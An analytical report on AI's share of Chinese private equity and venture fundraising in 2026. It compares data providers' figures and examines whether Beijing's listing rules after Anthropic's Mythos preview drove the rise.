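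Databases can also list a deal that probably never happened. PitchBook lists a $700 million raise by DeepSeek in August 2025, ten months before the round that other accounts describe as the company's first outside funding. Sources can disagree on the dates of real rounds too. 21st Century Business Herald puts DeepSeek's 2026 round in May and IT Juzi puts it in June, which changes the monthly figures but not the half-year total.

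**State investment.** Chinese governments often buy shares in companies to bring a factory or laboratory to their area. A database of all private share sales might include such a purchase, while one that tracks venture capital might exclude it as industrial policy. This could help explain why IT Juzi's private-market total is about twice DealStreetAsia's, with nearly four times as many deals. None of these providers reports state money separately, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the extra state purchases went mostly to ordinary manufacturers, including them would lower the AI share.

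The methods note in PitchBook-NVCA (2026), PitchBook's report on the United States, defines venture deals to include equity investment from almost any outside source, including companies and institutions, so the rules do not necessarily exclude state investors. Rounds that are partly debt also count. If PitchBook applies the same rules in China, its totals there include some borrowing as well as equity.

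**Currency.** Many of the larger start-ups raise money in dollars, which the providers convert to yuan at different rates. Helixon's round is worth 5.29 billion yuan in Zhidongxi's list, 5.53 billion in IT Juzi's and 5.7 billion in 21st Century Business Herald's. Moonshot raised $700 million in January and $2 billion in the second quarter. Zhidongxi's total for the company implies a rate of 6.72 yuan to the dollar, and IT Juzi's implies 7.0. The Herald's figure of 14.4 billion yuan, apparently for the $2 billion round, implies 7.2. The highest rate is 7% above the lowest, so exchange rates explain very little of why one provider's total is several times another's.

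### How far the shares agree

The providers agree more closely on the AI share than on the amounts. If a database misses many small deals of every kind, the AI total and the market total both shrink, so the share may hardly change. Missing a very large AI round or defining AI more narrowly lowers the share.

Both of those problems also affect DealStreetAsia's figure of 27%, which is well below IT Juzi's 48.6%. The first is labelling, because the AI share depends on whether embodied AI (robots) is included. In the second quarter, DealStreetAsia recorded $8.6 billion for AI and $5.6 billion for embodied AI, out of $26.7 billion for all start-ups. The AI share was 32% without embodied AI and 53% with it.

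Second, DealStreetAsia's second-quarter total is probably missing at least one very large round. KPMG puts that quarter's raises by DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot at $7.4 billion, $2.5 billion and $2 billion. Together they come to $11.9 billion, more than DealStreetAsia's total for all 162 AI deals in the quarter. If that total included DeepSeek's full round, only $1.2 billion would be left, too little for either of the others. DealStreetAsia must therefore have left out DeepSeek's round or both of the others, or recorded much smaller amounts for them.

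Correcting for both brings the half-year share close to IT Juzi's:

- Adding the second quarter's embodied AI to the AI total gives $18.3 billion out of $46.8 billion, or 39%.
- Adding DeepSeek's round to both totals raises the share to 47%. If StepFun's and Moonshot's rounds were the missing ones, it would be 44%.
- Embodied AI deals from the first quarter would raise it further, but DealStreetAsia gives no separate amount for them.

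*国内AI赛道上半年一级市场融资额较去年全年翻倍，估值跑在收入前面*, from 证券时报 (Securities Times), reports another figure close to IT Juzi's. Luo Yinyin, a partner at the investment firm Jingya Capital, said in October that AI had taken 47% of private-market funding in the first half. Her figure is weaker support than DealStreetAsia's data because the article does not name its source, which could well be IT Juzi's own database after revisions.

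"Almost half" is therefore a reasonable description of AI's share of private fundraising when AI includes robots. The dollar amount is much less certain. Even with DeepSeek's round and the second quarter's embodied AI funding added, DealStreetAsia's AI total is about $26 billion, compared with IT Juzi's $45 billion.

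## How the share compares with earlier years

AI's share of Chinese private fundraising roughly doubled between 2025 and early 2026, from 19.6% to 38.1%, according to PitchBook. Figures from Zero2IPO, a Beijing firm that researches venture capital and private equity, imply a steeper rise, from about 19% to about 47%. The providers define AI and the market differently, so comparisons between years are valid only within one provider's data.

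### PitchBook's series since 2018

Tng and George give the longest series for AI's share of venture investment, starting in 2023. Dividing AI investment by that share gives total venture investment. The last column is that total minus AI investment.

| Year | AI money | AI deals | AI share of venture money | Money outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $17.9 billion | 1,085 | – | – |
| 2019 | $10.6 billion | 962 | – | – |
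| 2020 | $16.5 billion | 958 | – | – |
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 | – | – |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 | – | – |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 | 11.7% | $59 billion |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 | 20.5% | $43 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 | 19.6% | $43 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 286 | 38.1% | $15 billion |

The share jumped twice, for different reasons. In 2024, AI companies raised only $3.2 billion more than in 2023, while other companies raised about $16 billion less. If other companies had raised as much as in 2023, AI's share would have reached 16% instead of 20.5%, so more than half of that jump came from the drop in their fundraising.

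AI companies raised almost as much in 102 days of 2026 as in all of 2025. At that pace they would raise about $33 billion in a year. Other companies were on course to raise about $53 billion, also more than in 2025, so the second jump in AI's share came entirely from the growth of AI funding.

That growth came from bigger rounds. AI companies closed deals at about the same rate as in 2025, but the average deal with a known value rose from $46.9 million to $199 million. The median rose only from $5.6 million to $7.4 million, so a few very large deals accounted for most of the increase in the average.

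A single deal can affect the share over a period as short as 102 days, but even if Rokid's round were not counted as AI funding, the 2026 share would be about ten percentage points above 2025's.

### Zero2IPO's first quarter

According to OODA Loop (2026), a site that relays technology news, Zero2IPO counted more than 110 billion yuan of investment in AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% from the same quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the value of all venture capital and private equity investment rose just over 15% to 234.4 billion yuan, and the number of deals rose nearly 5% to 2,568.

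AI start-ups raised 110 billion yuan of the 234.4 billion total, or 47%. The growth rates imply that a year earlier they raised about 39 billion yuan in a market of about 204 billion, or 19%.

"More than 110 billion" is a rounded figure, and each extra billion would add about 0.4 percentage points to the 2026 share. The share multiplied by about 2.5 whatever the exact amounts were, because AI funding grew to 2.85 times its earlier level and the market to 1.15 times.

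It is less certain what the figures cover. OODA Loop names Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax as leading recipients, but Zhipu and MiniMax probably raised most of their money that quarter through their January IPOs. Either OODA Loop's summary is imprecise or Zero2IPO counts money that investment funds put into IPOs. The two IPOs raised about $1.2 billion by PitchBook's figures, or 8 billion yuan. Removing all of that from both the AI total and the overall total would lower the share only from 47% to 45%.

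Zero2IPO puts AI's share at 47%, close to IT Juzi's 48.6%, but its figure covers only January to March. By its count, the share was already near half before Anthropic previewed Mythos in April.

### Other comparisons with 2025

AI start-ups raised 27% of all start-up funding in the first half of 2026, compared with between 6% and 8% in 2025. Both shares exclude embodied AI. The 2025 share is an estimate based on DealStreetAsia's report that AI start-ups raised $12.7 billion in the first half of 2026, a "3.6x increase" on all of 2025. If that means 3.6 times as much, AI start-ups raised $3.5 billion in 2025; if it means 4.6 times, they raised $2.8 billion. Start-ups of all kinds raised $46.3 billion that year.

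TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%* reports figures from the state broadcaster CCTV for the first nine months of the year. Equity investment rose 27.5% to 936.4 billion yuan, and investment in AI and robotics rose 212% to more than 400 billion. AI and robotics together therefore received about 43% of the total, up from 17% a year earlier. CCTV doesn't name the data firm, but it may well be Zero2IPO, since the number of deals and the growth in AI's share are both similar to that firm's first-quarter figures.

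IT Juzi's data allow only a rough estimate of AI's share in 2025. *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (Hu, 2026) reports that AI companies raised more in the first half of 2026 than in the whole previous year, so their 2025 total must be below 308 billion yuan. IT Juzi counted 9,471 deals across the market in 2025. Third-quarter deals averaged about 97 million yuan, and if the other quarters were similar, the market total was about 920 billion yuan. On that estimate, AI's share was at most about a third.

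The 2025 share could have been much lower. According to an October headline in Securities Times, AI funding in the first half of 2026 was double the total for all of 2025. If that holds for IT Juzi's data, the 2025 share was about 17%.

| Data | Earlier period | AI share | 2026 period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | 2025 | 19.6% | 1 January–12 April | 38.1% |
| Zero2IPO | January–March 2025 | 19% | January–March | 47% |
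| DealStreetAsia | 2025 | 6–8% | January–June | 27% |
| CCTV, AI and robotics | January–September 2025 | 17% | January–September | 43% |
| IT Juzi | 2025 | a third at most (estimate) | January–June | 48.6% |

### Compared with the 2021 peak

Chinese venture investment peaked in 2021, fell for at least two years and recovered in 2025. The yearly totals come from *第三季度创投市场量额齐升 单季投融资超4000亿元* (2026), an analysis of IT Juzi's data by the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The 2026 amount is the sum of the newspaper's third-quarter total and IT Juzi's half-year figure, published in July.

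| Period | Deals | Money raised (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,331 | 1,495.5 |
| 2022 | 7,697 | 992.1 |
| 2023 | 6,907 | 796.7 |
| January–September 2026 | 9,442 | about 1,058 |

There were more deals in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2021, and the 2025 total was also slightly higher than 2021's. By value, 2026 was still about 30% below 2021 at the end of September. To match 2021, companies would have to raise about 438 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, slightly more than the 424.8 billion they raised in the third.

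The real gap may be smaller, because IT Juzi adds some deals to its database late. By November, its count for the first half of 2026 had reached 5,876 deals, almost 10% more than in July. Deals added late tend to be small, so the total amount raised has probably grown by a smaller percentage.

The average deal was 160 million yuan in 2021, compared with 119 million in the third quarter of 2026. Deals with undisclosed amounts make both averages a little low. The 2026 market has more deals than the 2021 market did, but the average is smaller despite some very large rounds at the top.

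If the pace of early 2026 continued all year, AI companies would raise 40% more money than in 2021 in about a quarter fewer deals, according to PitchBook's data.

In DealStreetAsia's narrower start-up data, funding in 2026 has already passed its old peak. Start-ups raised $26.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with an average of $22.2 billion a quarter around late 2020 and 2021. They raised 64 rounds of $100 million or more, almost as many as the 65 and 69 in the busiest quarters of 2021.

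### Whether AI displaced other investment

AI's share rose in Zero2IPO's first-quarter figures both because AI companies raised more and because other companies raised less. AI funding rose by about 71 billion yuan, while funding for all other companies fell by a quarter, from about 165 billion to 124 billion. If other companies had raised as much as before, AI's share would still have reached 40%. AI's own growth therefore explains about 21 of the 28 percentage points it gained, and the fall elsewhere explains the other 7.

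AI companies raised 71 billion yuan more than before, while other companies raised 41 billion yuan less. At most 41 billion yuan of the AI increase can therefore be money that would otherwise have kept other sectors at their old level. The rest, at least 30 billion yuan, was new to the market.

Other data sets mostly disagree that funding outside AI fell at all.

| Data | Comparison | Money outside AI, before | Money outside AI, after | Change |
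|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2IPO | January–March, 2025 and 2026 | 165 billion yuan | 124 billion yuan | −25% |
| CCTV, also without robotics | January–September, 2025 and 2026 | 606 billion yuan | 536 billion yuan | −12% |
| PitchBook | 2025, and the yearly pace to 12 April 2026 | $43 billion | $53 billion | +23% |
| DealStreetAsia, also without embodied AI | April–June, 2025 and 2026 | $11 billion at most | $12.5 billion | at least +14% |
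| IT Juzi, also without robots | July–September, 2025 and 2026 | 244 billion yuan at most | 258 billion yuan | at least +6% |

The last two rows use the entire 2025 market, including AI, as the baseline because the AI amounts for those quarters are unknown. Companies outside AI and robotics raised more in the third quarter of 2026 than all companies raised a year earlier. The true increase must be larger than 6%, unless IT Juzi's other industry categories for 2026 include a lot of AI funding.

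Industry categories such as manufacturing include some AI companies, since an AI chip maker can be classified as a manufacturer. If AI, broadly defined, took 48.6% of equity financing in the third quarter, as it did in the first half, the rest of the market would be 218 billion yuan. That would still be an increase from the third quarter of 2025 if AI's share then was more than about 10%, which it very probably was.

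Zero2IPO's figures may look different because they cover private equity as well as venture capital. Private equity includes large purchases in mature industries, and a few of these can shift a quarter's total by tens of billions of yuan. Funding outside AI fell by 25% in the first quarter, but the decline then seems to have eased. If the CCTV figures come from Zero2IPO and define AI in the same way, the fall was only about 7% from April to September.

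Some sectors have lost their funding, but they lost most of it before the AI boom. Liang reports in *China’s Private Equity Divide Deepens as Capital Floods Hard Tech* that funding for second-hand e-commerce and clothing fell by more than 90% in five years. IT Juzi counts more than 50,000 companies, mostly in entertainment, finance and traditional manufacturing, that have raised nothing further since 2019. The money that left these sectors in 2022 and 2023 can't have gone to AI, because AI funding was also shrinking. It fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, according to PitchBook.

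AI fundraising could now plausibly reduce the money available to other companies. Liang quotes Wang Lin of CDH Investments, who said that some start-ups make investors commit to the next round when they join the current one. A fund that has promised its money in advance has less left for other companies. Popular start-ups can also raise money again quickly. The robotics company Spirit AI raised 3 billion yuan in 30 days.

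But the pool of money has been growing too. Yicai's *前三季度万亿元资金涌入股权投资市场* (2026) cites the data firm Zerone, which counted 1.02 trillion yuan of institutional commitments to investment funds in the first nine months. Commitments were up 43% on a year earlier and had already passed their level for the whole of 2025. (This trillion is money promised to funds, so dividing AI funding by it would not give an AI share.)

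Most of AI's gain in 2026 therefore seems to be additional money rather than money diverted from other companies. If Zero2IPO's figures are right, AI probably did displace some other investment early in the year. Most of the money outside AI goes to factories and laboratories, so a healthy total there doesn't mean that a clothing start-up can easily raise funds. The totals also don't show what investors would have done without the AI boom. They might have backed other companies or kept the money out of start-ups altogether, as many did in 2023.

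### After June

IT Juzi counted 3,566 deals in the third quarter, 42.1% more than a year earlier, and the money raised grew 74.3%. 北京商报 lists the five industries with the most deals, from which the shares can be calculated.

| July to September 2026 | Deals | Money raised (billion yuan) | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | 1,493 | 157.5 | 37% |
| Artificial intelligence | 513 | 112.6 | 26.5% |
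| Robots | 339 | 54.1 | 13% |
| Health care | 473 | 31.2 | 7% |
| Frontier technology | 139 | 20.0 | 5% |
| Everything else | 609 | 49.4 | 12% |
| Whole private market | 3,566 | 424.8 | 100% |

The 26.5% share uses IT Juzi's AI industry category, while the earlier 48.6% uses its AI tag. The category leaves out robotics companies and probably many chip makers, so the lower figure does not represent a fall. AI and robotics together come to 39%, which is a fairer comparison with 48.6%.

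The share would return to 48.6% only if the other categories contained another 40 billion yuan of AI-tagged deals, equal to about a quarter of the money in advanced manufacturing. That is possible, but a modest fall seems likelier because AI and robots made up 24% of the third quarter's deals, close to the 22.5% that carried the AI tag in the first half. If the two groups are about equally broad, AI's share of the money fell by several percentage points. DeepSeek's June round also lifted the first-half share.

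If CCTV's figures come from Zero2IPO, they also suggest that AI's share fell, from 47% in the first quarter to about 41% over the following six months, even though the later figure includes robotics. Several investors told CCTV that the market had become more rational since the middle of the year and that they now paid more attention to whether a technology could be sold.

A lower share would reflect faster growth in the rest of the market rather than less money for AI. Companies with the AI tag raised about 154 billion yuan a quarter in the first half, and AI and robot companies raised 167 billion in the third quarter.

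Investment in robotics slowed in the autumn. According to Yicai's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026), IT Juzi recorded 70 embodied AI rounds between the start of October and 18 November, or ten a week, compared with about twelve a week in the first half. Rounds recorded late could close most of that gap. Only two companies raised more than 1 billion yuan in those seven weeks, when the first-half pace would have produced six or seven such rounds. Late recording is less likely to explain this drop, because rounds that large rarely go unnoticed for long.

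Investors also pulled back. HongShan, one of China's best-known venture firms, backed no embodied AI companies in that period, and IDG Capital and Hillhouse backed one each. Makers of parts such as sensors and robot hands were still raising money, and the founder of the sensor company Bluepoint Touch told Yicai he had seen no real pullback among suppliers.

Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, summarised reports from early October that DeepSeek, a language-model company, was raising at least $12 billion (about 82 billion yuan) and perhaps as much as $15 billion. If the round closes by December and the fourth quarter otherwise matches the third, it would raise the share of AI and robots from 39% to 49% and push the year's total past the 2021 record.

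## Whether Beijing's measures after Mythos caused the rise

Beijing's measures after Mythos probably added little to AI's 48.6% share. Most of the rise came before the measures, which mainly concern stock-exchange listings, and the figure excludes those. Mythos itself may have added a few percentage points, because DeepSeek's founder reportedly decided to take outside money in response to it.

The August news report linked the fundraising to government support without spelling out how one led to the other. As a causal claim, it needs three premises:

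1. AI's share of fundraising rose after the measures.
2. Beijing took the measures in response to Mythos.
3. The measures affected the private rounds that the 48.6% counts.

### What the authorities did, and when

| Date | Event | Fundraising it directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The securities regulator opens the fifth listing standard to AI companies and starts a pilot of pre-review | Mainland IPOs |
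| 9 February 2026 | The mainland exchanges ease share sales by unprofitable listed technology companies | Share placements |
| 13 March 2026 | The new five-year plan calls for more development of large models | None directly |
| **April 2026** | **Anthropic previews Mythos** | |
| 17 June 2026 | The Shanghai exchange publishes the tests that large-model developers must meet under the fifth standard | Mainland IPOs |
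| 23 July 2026 | Shanghai releases a plan for technology funds and pre-profit listings | Private rounds and mainland IPOs |

The February rule lets an unprofitable technology company raise more money from investors six months after its IPO, according to Trivium China's *China’s stock markets ease funding rules for tech startups* (2026). This helps because such a company can spend its IPO proceeds quickly. China Daily's *China's stock exchanges optimize refinancing rules to support innovation* (2026) reported that the same package promised faster reviews for well-run listed companies. Both changes apply only to companies already listed on the mainland. They could encourage private investors a little, because a company that raised a modest amount in its IPO would have another chance to raise money.

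The fifth listing standard matters more to start-ups because it lets a company list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, before it has made a profit. Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) describes the standard as based on market value and research instead of earnings. Shen reports that a company needs an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan ($591 million). The best-known developers can easily meet this requirement; DeepSeek's June valuation, for example, was about 85 times as high.

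The harder tests are in the guideline of 17 June, Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*. A large-model developer has to meet all of these:

- Its main business is developing large models itself, or providing services or applications based on them, in an area that national technology policy supports.
- It has a clear technical lead and major research results, or it leads a national AI project. Evidence includes its rankings over the past year in leading Chinese and foreign model evaluations.
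- At least one of its models is already on the market and in large-scale use when it applies. The company can show this with user numbers, recent model calls or download rankings.
- It has the state approvals and filings that its models need.
- It ranks near the top of its industry, and has a large potential market and a definite plan for making money.
- It complies with the rules on national security, data, privacy and intellectual property, and with export rules if it does business abroad.

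The guideline took effect on the day it was published. It sets no minimum for users, calls or rankings, so the exchange has a lot of discretion.

The guideline also changed less than the coverage suggested. The regulator had said in June 2025 that AI companies could use the fifth standard, along with companies in commercial space and low-altitude aviation. So an investor considering a model developer in January 2026 already knew that the company could, in principle, list without profits. The guideline set out what to put in the application.

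Pre-review lets a company settle difficult questions with regulators before it formally applies for an IPO. CXMT was the first company to complete it, according to *China channels $28 trillion capital markets into AI race with US* (Sunil, 2026). The official review period doesn't include pre-review, so a quick formal approval can follow months of less visible preparation.

Formal approvals were quick for favoured companies too. Unitree passed the exchange's review in 73 days. Yicai's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* reports that CXMT and Unitree obtained registration, the regulator's final clearance, in three to six months. Both reviews probably began too early to be a response to Mythos. Global Times reported on 17 June that Unitree had already passed the listing committee, which means it applied by about 5 April. CXMT had already been through pre-review when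 it was updating its prospectus in May.

Shanghai's July plan is the only measure after Mythos that directly concerns private rounds. The city wants to encourage funds for "choke point" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers. Nurmamat (2026) reports that state-owned companies, government-backed funds and private investors would pool their money in these funds. The city also hopes to attract yuan held outside the mainland. The official notice is dated 30 June, the last day of the period the 48.6% covers, so funds set up under the plan can't have contributed to that figure.

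### Whether the share rose after the measures

AI companies received about 47% of venture capital and private equity investment from January to March, before Anthropic previewed Mythos, according to Zero2IPO. PitchBook puts the share lower, at 38.1% for the period to 12 April, but that is still about double its figure for 2025. The February rule and the five-year plan were the only 2026 measures that came early enough to affect the first quarter, and neither can have been a response to Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet shown.

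DealStreetAsia's data fit the causal claim better, because they show AI's share rising after Mythos. AI's share of start-up funding, excluding embodied AI, rose from about 20% in the first quarter to 32% in the second. The first-quarter share is calculated by subtracting DealStreetAsia's second-quarter figures from its half-year figures. However, the database seems to be missing one or more of the largest rounds, which makes its quarterly shares unreliable.

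Even if that rise is real, the June guideline can't explain much of it. Only 13 of the half-year's 181 days remained after 17 June, and a large private round takes much longer than that to arrange. DeepSeek's took about two months from the first press report to completion, and it closed in mid-June, around when the guideline appeared. Investors might have anticipated the guideline, but they could have been anticipating it since June 2025.

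The third quarter would be a better test of the June guideline. AI's share seems to have fallen then, although the amount AI companies raised still went up. If CCTV's nine-month figures come from Zero2IPO, AI companies raised about 110 billion yuan in the first quarter and, including robotics, averaged about 145 billion a quarter over the next two. Companies outside AI raised 124 billion in the first quarter and then about 206 billion a quarter. The measures could have helped AI companies raise more money without raising their share, if something else helped the rest of the market even more.

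### Whether the measures answered Mythos

There is fairly good evidence that the guideline carried out existing policy. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's explanatory note, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号》起草说明*, cites the regulator's June 2025 reforms and the five-year plan of 13 March as background. It quotes the plan's call to develop general-purpose and industry-specific models together, and the guideline covers both kinds. The guideline, the note and the exchange's public statement do not mention Mythos.

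The public statement closest to the claim in the August report is the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines* (2026), which calls large models "the focal point of global technological competition" and says that their developers urgently need support from the capital market. The exchange could have had Mythos in mind, or any other American model, or the American companies' access to capital. The Standard's *China to support IPOs by future industry startups large model companies* mentioned the announcement alongside the large Wall Street IPOs of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic.

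Wu Qing, who chairs the securities regulator, announced the change in a speech in Shanghai the same day. According to Global Times, he spoke of a technological revolution led by AI and said that the world's major capital markets were speeding up their own reforms. Neither the Global Times account nor the preamble to Shanghai's notice mentions Mythos. The preamble cites two earlier city documents and a policy on technology finance from seven national ministries.

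Regulators discussed Mythos at about this time, but as a security problem. On 16 June, the day before the guideline came out, a Tsinghua University centre and a finance forum held a seminar on the risks that Mythos posed to the financial system. Nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended, according to Trivium China (2026). The seminar doesn't connect Mythos to the listing rules, and the guideline was surely finished by then, since the exchange says it had studied the industry and consulted on the draft.

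Official silence about Mythos is weak evidence that it didn't prompt the measures, since a Chinese agency would have little reason to credit an American company for its policy. The dates are stronger evidence, because Beijing had committed to opening the fifth standard to AI about ten months before the Mythos preview. At most, Mythos could have affected how soon the details came out or how generous they were.

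Beijing has previously increased technology funding after foreign AI breakthroughs. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes two renewals of the national chip fund, in 2019 after Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and in 2024 after ChatGPT. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so these responses took between one and three years. A response to Mythos within two months would have been unusually fast.

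### How easier listings could raise private funding

The third premise is plausible even though IT Juzi excludes IPOs, because the prospect of a listing affects what private investors will pay.

Suppose a fund expects its stake in a start-up to be worth 300 million yuan in four years if the company lists, and 50 million if it doesn't. With a 40% chance of a listing, the stake is worth 150 million on average. If a new rule raises the chance to 60%, the average becomes 200 million, and the fund can pay a third more for the same stake. A start-up that sells the same percentage of itself then raises a third more money. This would produce larger rounds without more deals, which is roughly what happened in 2026, though anything else that raised valuations would have the same effect.

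Chinese investment contracts make the effect stronger. According to Wang, more than 80% of venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as an IPO date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable. A better chance of listing makes a ruinous buyback less likely, so the founder of a start-up with such a clause can more safely accept a large investment.

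The guideline also gives companies a reason to raise a private round before listing. According to the explanatory note, the exchange considers investment by experienced professional institutions important when judging a company's standing in the industry. A developer that hopes to list therefore benefits from having well-known funds as shareholders.

Sunil reports that by August, Moonshot had told investors it was preparing to go public within six months, and DeepSeek had started preparing for an IPO. Zhipu and MiniMax wanted mainland listings in addition to their Hong Kong ones. This fits the theory that the rules raised expectations, but the reports date from after the first half of the year.

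Valuations had also risen substantially before the guideline appeared. Moonshot was worth $10 billion in its January round, according to Fortune (2026), and Gu and colleagues report that it was seeking money at a valuation of $18 billion by May. DeepSeek's valuation rose from just over $10 billion in the first reports in April to more than $50 billion in June. If expected listings drove these increases, investors were relying on the 2025 reforms or on the companies listing in Hong Kong.

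Mainland exchanges offered technology investors few exits in the first half of 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reported in late June that technology IPOs there had raised only $3.1 billion so far that year. That was about 7% of what AI companies raised privately in the half-year. CXMT's shares rose 466% on their first day in July and Unitree's rose 460% in August, as Fortune (2026) reported, so these listings could have encouraged private investors only in the second half.

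The exchanges became stricter in the second half. They accepted six new IPO applications between July and early November, compared with 242 in the first half, according to Yicai. Some of that difference is seasonal, because companies hurry to apply before their year-end accounts expire on 30 June. But 43 companies had their reviews or registrations terminated, 11 more than in the whole first half, and many were chip companies. Yicai attributes the slowdown to falling share prices and closer scrutiny. Investors who bought into start-ups in June because an exit looked easier may have found it harder than they expected by November.

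Caixin's *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* (2026) reports that no private equity or venture capital manager succeeded in registering with the industry's official association in June, the first time this had happened in the 12 years of the registration system. Existing managers could still invest, so this did not necessarily reduce funding right away. But it is harder to describe the government's policy that month as a general push to get more money into start-ups.

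### Mythos and DeepSeek's decision to raise money

The best evidence that Mythos affected private fundraising concerns a single company. *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek* (The Information, 2026) cites three people familiar with the thinking of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, who said the Mythos preview prompted him to seek outside money. That led to the company's $7.4 billion round in June. The three are unnamed, but they were describing the motive of the only person who could make the decision.

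Earlier, in April, *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) quoted an industry insider who thought DeepSeek's main motive was instead to keep its staff. Its researchers held share options, but no outside investor had valued the company, so nobody could say what the options were worth. Rivals were offering some researchers at least double their pay. Several had left, including Luo Fuli, who joined Xiaomi in November 2025, well before Mythos. Another entrepreneur told Yicai that Liang could not subsidise DeepSeek from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, indefinitely.

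The round's growth suggests that both accounts could be right. When The Information first reported the plan on 17 April, DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million. That would have been enough to set a price for the staff options, but would have covered little of the cost of competing with Anthropic. Five days later the company was talking to Tencent and Alibaba at twice the valuation. By June the round was about 25 times the size first reported, according to figures in The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Staff options don't explain that increase, but the cost of matching Mythos might, and so might finding that investors would put in far more than DeepSeek had asked for.

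The timing fits either a quick decision or one that Liang was already considering. Anthropic released the Mythos preview in April, at most 16 days before the first report of the fundraising. That is very fast for a founder who had turned down investors for three years, and the staff departures suggest that he had other reasons to reconsider before Mythos appeared.

If Mythos did cause the round, Beijing's listing rules did not contribute. This would support a version of the August report's account in which fear of an American model led a Chinese company to raise money, but not the version in which the government's response produced the boom. The Next Web made the first argument in June, claiming that American pressure was increasing Chinese fundraising, with DeepSeek as its main example. It also cited China's 381 unicorns, private start-ups worth at least $1 billion, but that number had risen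 by 38 over a year that was mostly before Mythos.

### How large the effect could be

The half-year totals allow a rough upper estimate. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, and subtracting that from both the AI total and the private-market total gives the share without the round.

The next two rows add a generous allowance for the listing measures, based on the assumption that easier listings let every other large-model company raise a third more than it otherwise would, as in the fund example above. The same assumption is then extended to embodied AI, because the exchange also eased listings for robotics companies on 17 June. On this assumption, each of those rounds would have been a quarter smaller without the measures.

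| January to June 2026 | AI money (billion yuan) | Private market (billion yuan) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As IT Juzi reported | 307.7 | 633 | 48.6% |
| Without DeepSeek's round | 258 | 583 | 44% |
| Also with other large-model rounds a quarter smaller | 230 | 556 | 41% |
| Also with embodied AI rounds a quarter smaller | 208 | 533 | 39% |

The last row is about ten percentage points below the reported share. IT Juzi's figure for 2025 was probably around 17%, so even by this estimate the measures account for less than a third of the rise. The estimate also overstates the effect of the listing measures, because it applies that effect to rounds from the whole half-year, although the guideline existed for only the last two weeks.

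The estimate assumes that the extra money would otherwise have stayed out of the private market. If investors would have put all of it into companies outside AI, the last row would be 33%, and Mythos and the measures together could explain about half of the rise. That is unlikely, because most of AI's gain in 2026 seems to have been additional money. Liang himself supplied about 20 billion yuan of DeepSeek's round, and he would be very unlikely to have invested that in someone else's start-up.

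DeepSeek's round accounts for between four and five points of the ten. The rest depends on an assumed effect that nobody has measured.

### What else raised the share

The January listings in Hong Kong fit the timing of the rise best. Six Chinese AI and chip companies raised $3.6 billion there that month, according to The Wire China. That is about 24 billion yuan, nearly as much as the 27.4 billion yuan that all 31 mainland IPOs raised in the first quarter, according to KPMG. KPMG's mainland total was only 8% higher than a year earlier, so mainland listings had barely picked up when AI's share of private funding was already near half.

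The share prices mattered at least as much as the amounts. Fortune reported in April that Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% from their IPO price by 12 April, and MiniMax's more than 470%. Private investors could now see what the stock market would pay for a Chinese model developer, even one with heavy losses. The argument that the June guideline had an effect relies on the same exit mechanism, but that mechanism started five months earlier, with actual share prices instead of a promise. Beijing also had some influence over these listings, because mainland companies have to file with the securities regulator before they list in Hong Kong, but that requirement was already several years old.

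**DeepSeek's 2025 model** is a weaker explanation on its own. Gu and colleagues describe how it narrowed the gap between Chinese and foreign developers and made investors take the Chinese ones more seriously. But it came out in January 2025, and PitchBook's AI share for that year was slightly lower than for 2024. If the model caused the rise in early 2026, the effect took a year to appear. It may have been a necessary first step that convinced investors Chinese developers could compete, before the Hong Kong listings gave investors a way to profit. The companies' sales were also growing quickly. MiniMax's revenue rose 159% in 2025, though only to $79 million.

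**Government support from before Mythos** probably mattered more than the measures after it. The five-year plan came out on 13 March, too late to have caused most of the first quarter's deals, but Wang traces the state's promotion of AI back to 2017. The central government set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025 and a 100 billion yuan venture fund less than a year later. Wang argues that when Beijing names a priority, local governments change what their funds invest in, and private investors follow. She gives humanoid robots as an example. The industry ministry published guidelines for them in November 2023, local governments created robot funds soon afterwards, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers.

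Her account would explain a gradual rise better than a sudden one. State support had been growing for years while AI's share in PitchBook's data stayed at about a fifth. The two new national funds might explain some of the jump, but the second started too recently to have made many investments by March 2026. CITIC Securities, a brokerage quoted in iTiger's *Three Major Exchanges Jointly Enhance Refinancing Rules*, linked the February rule to the five-year plan's economic and financial reforms, so it looks like another step in a long programme.

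**The worldwide AI boom** is the other cause whose timing fits the rise. Gu and colleagues describe Chinese fundraising as a parallel to American fundraising, with investors benchmarking Chinese companies against American valuations. Semafor reported that Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion and OpenAI $122 billion when DeepSeek closed its round. A boom that large would probably have raised AI's share of Chinese equity financing even if Beijing had done nothing new in 2026.

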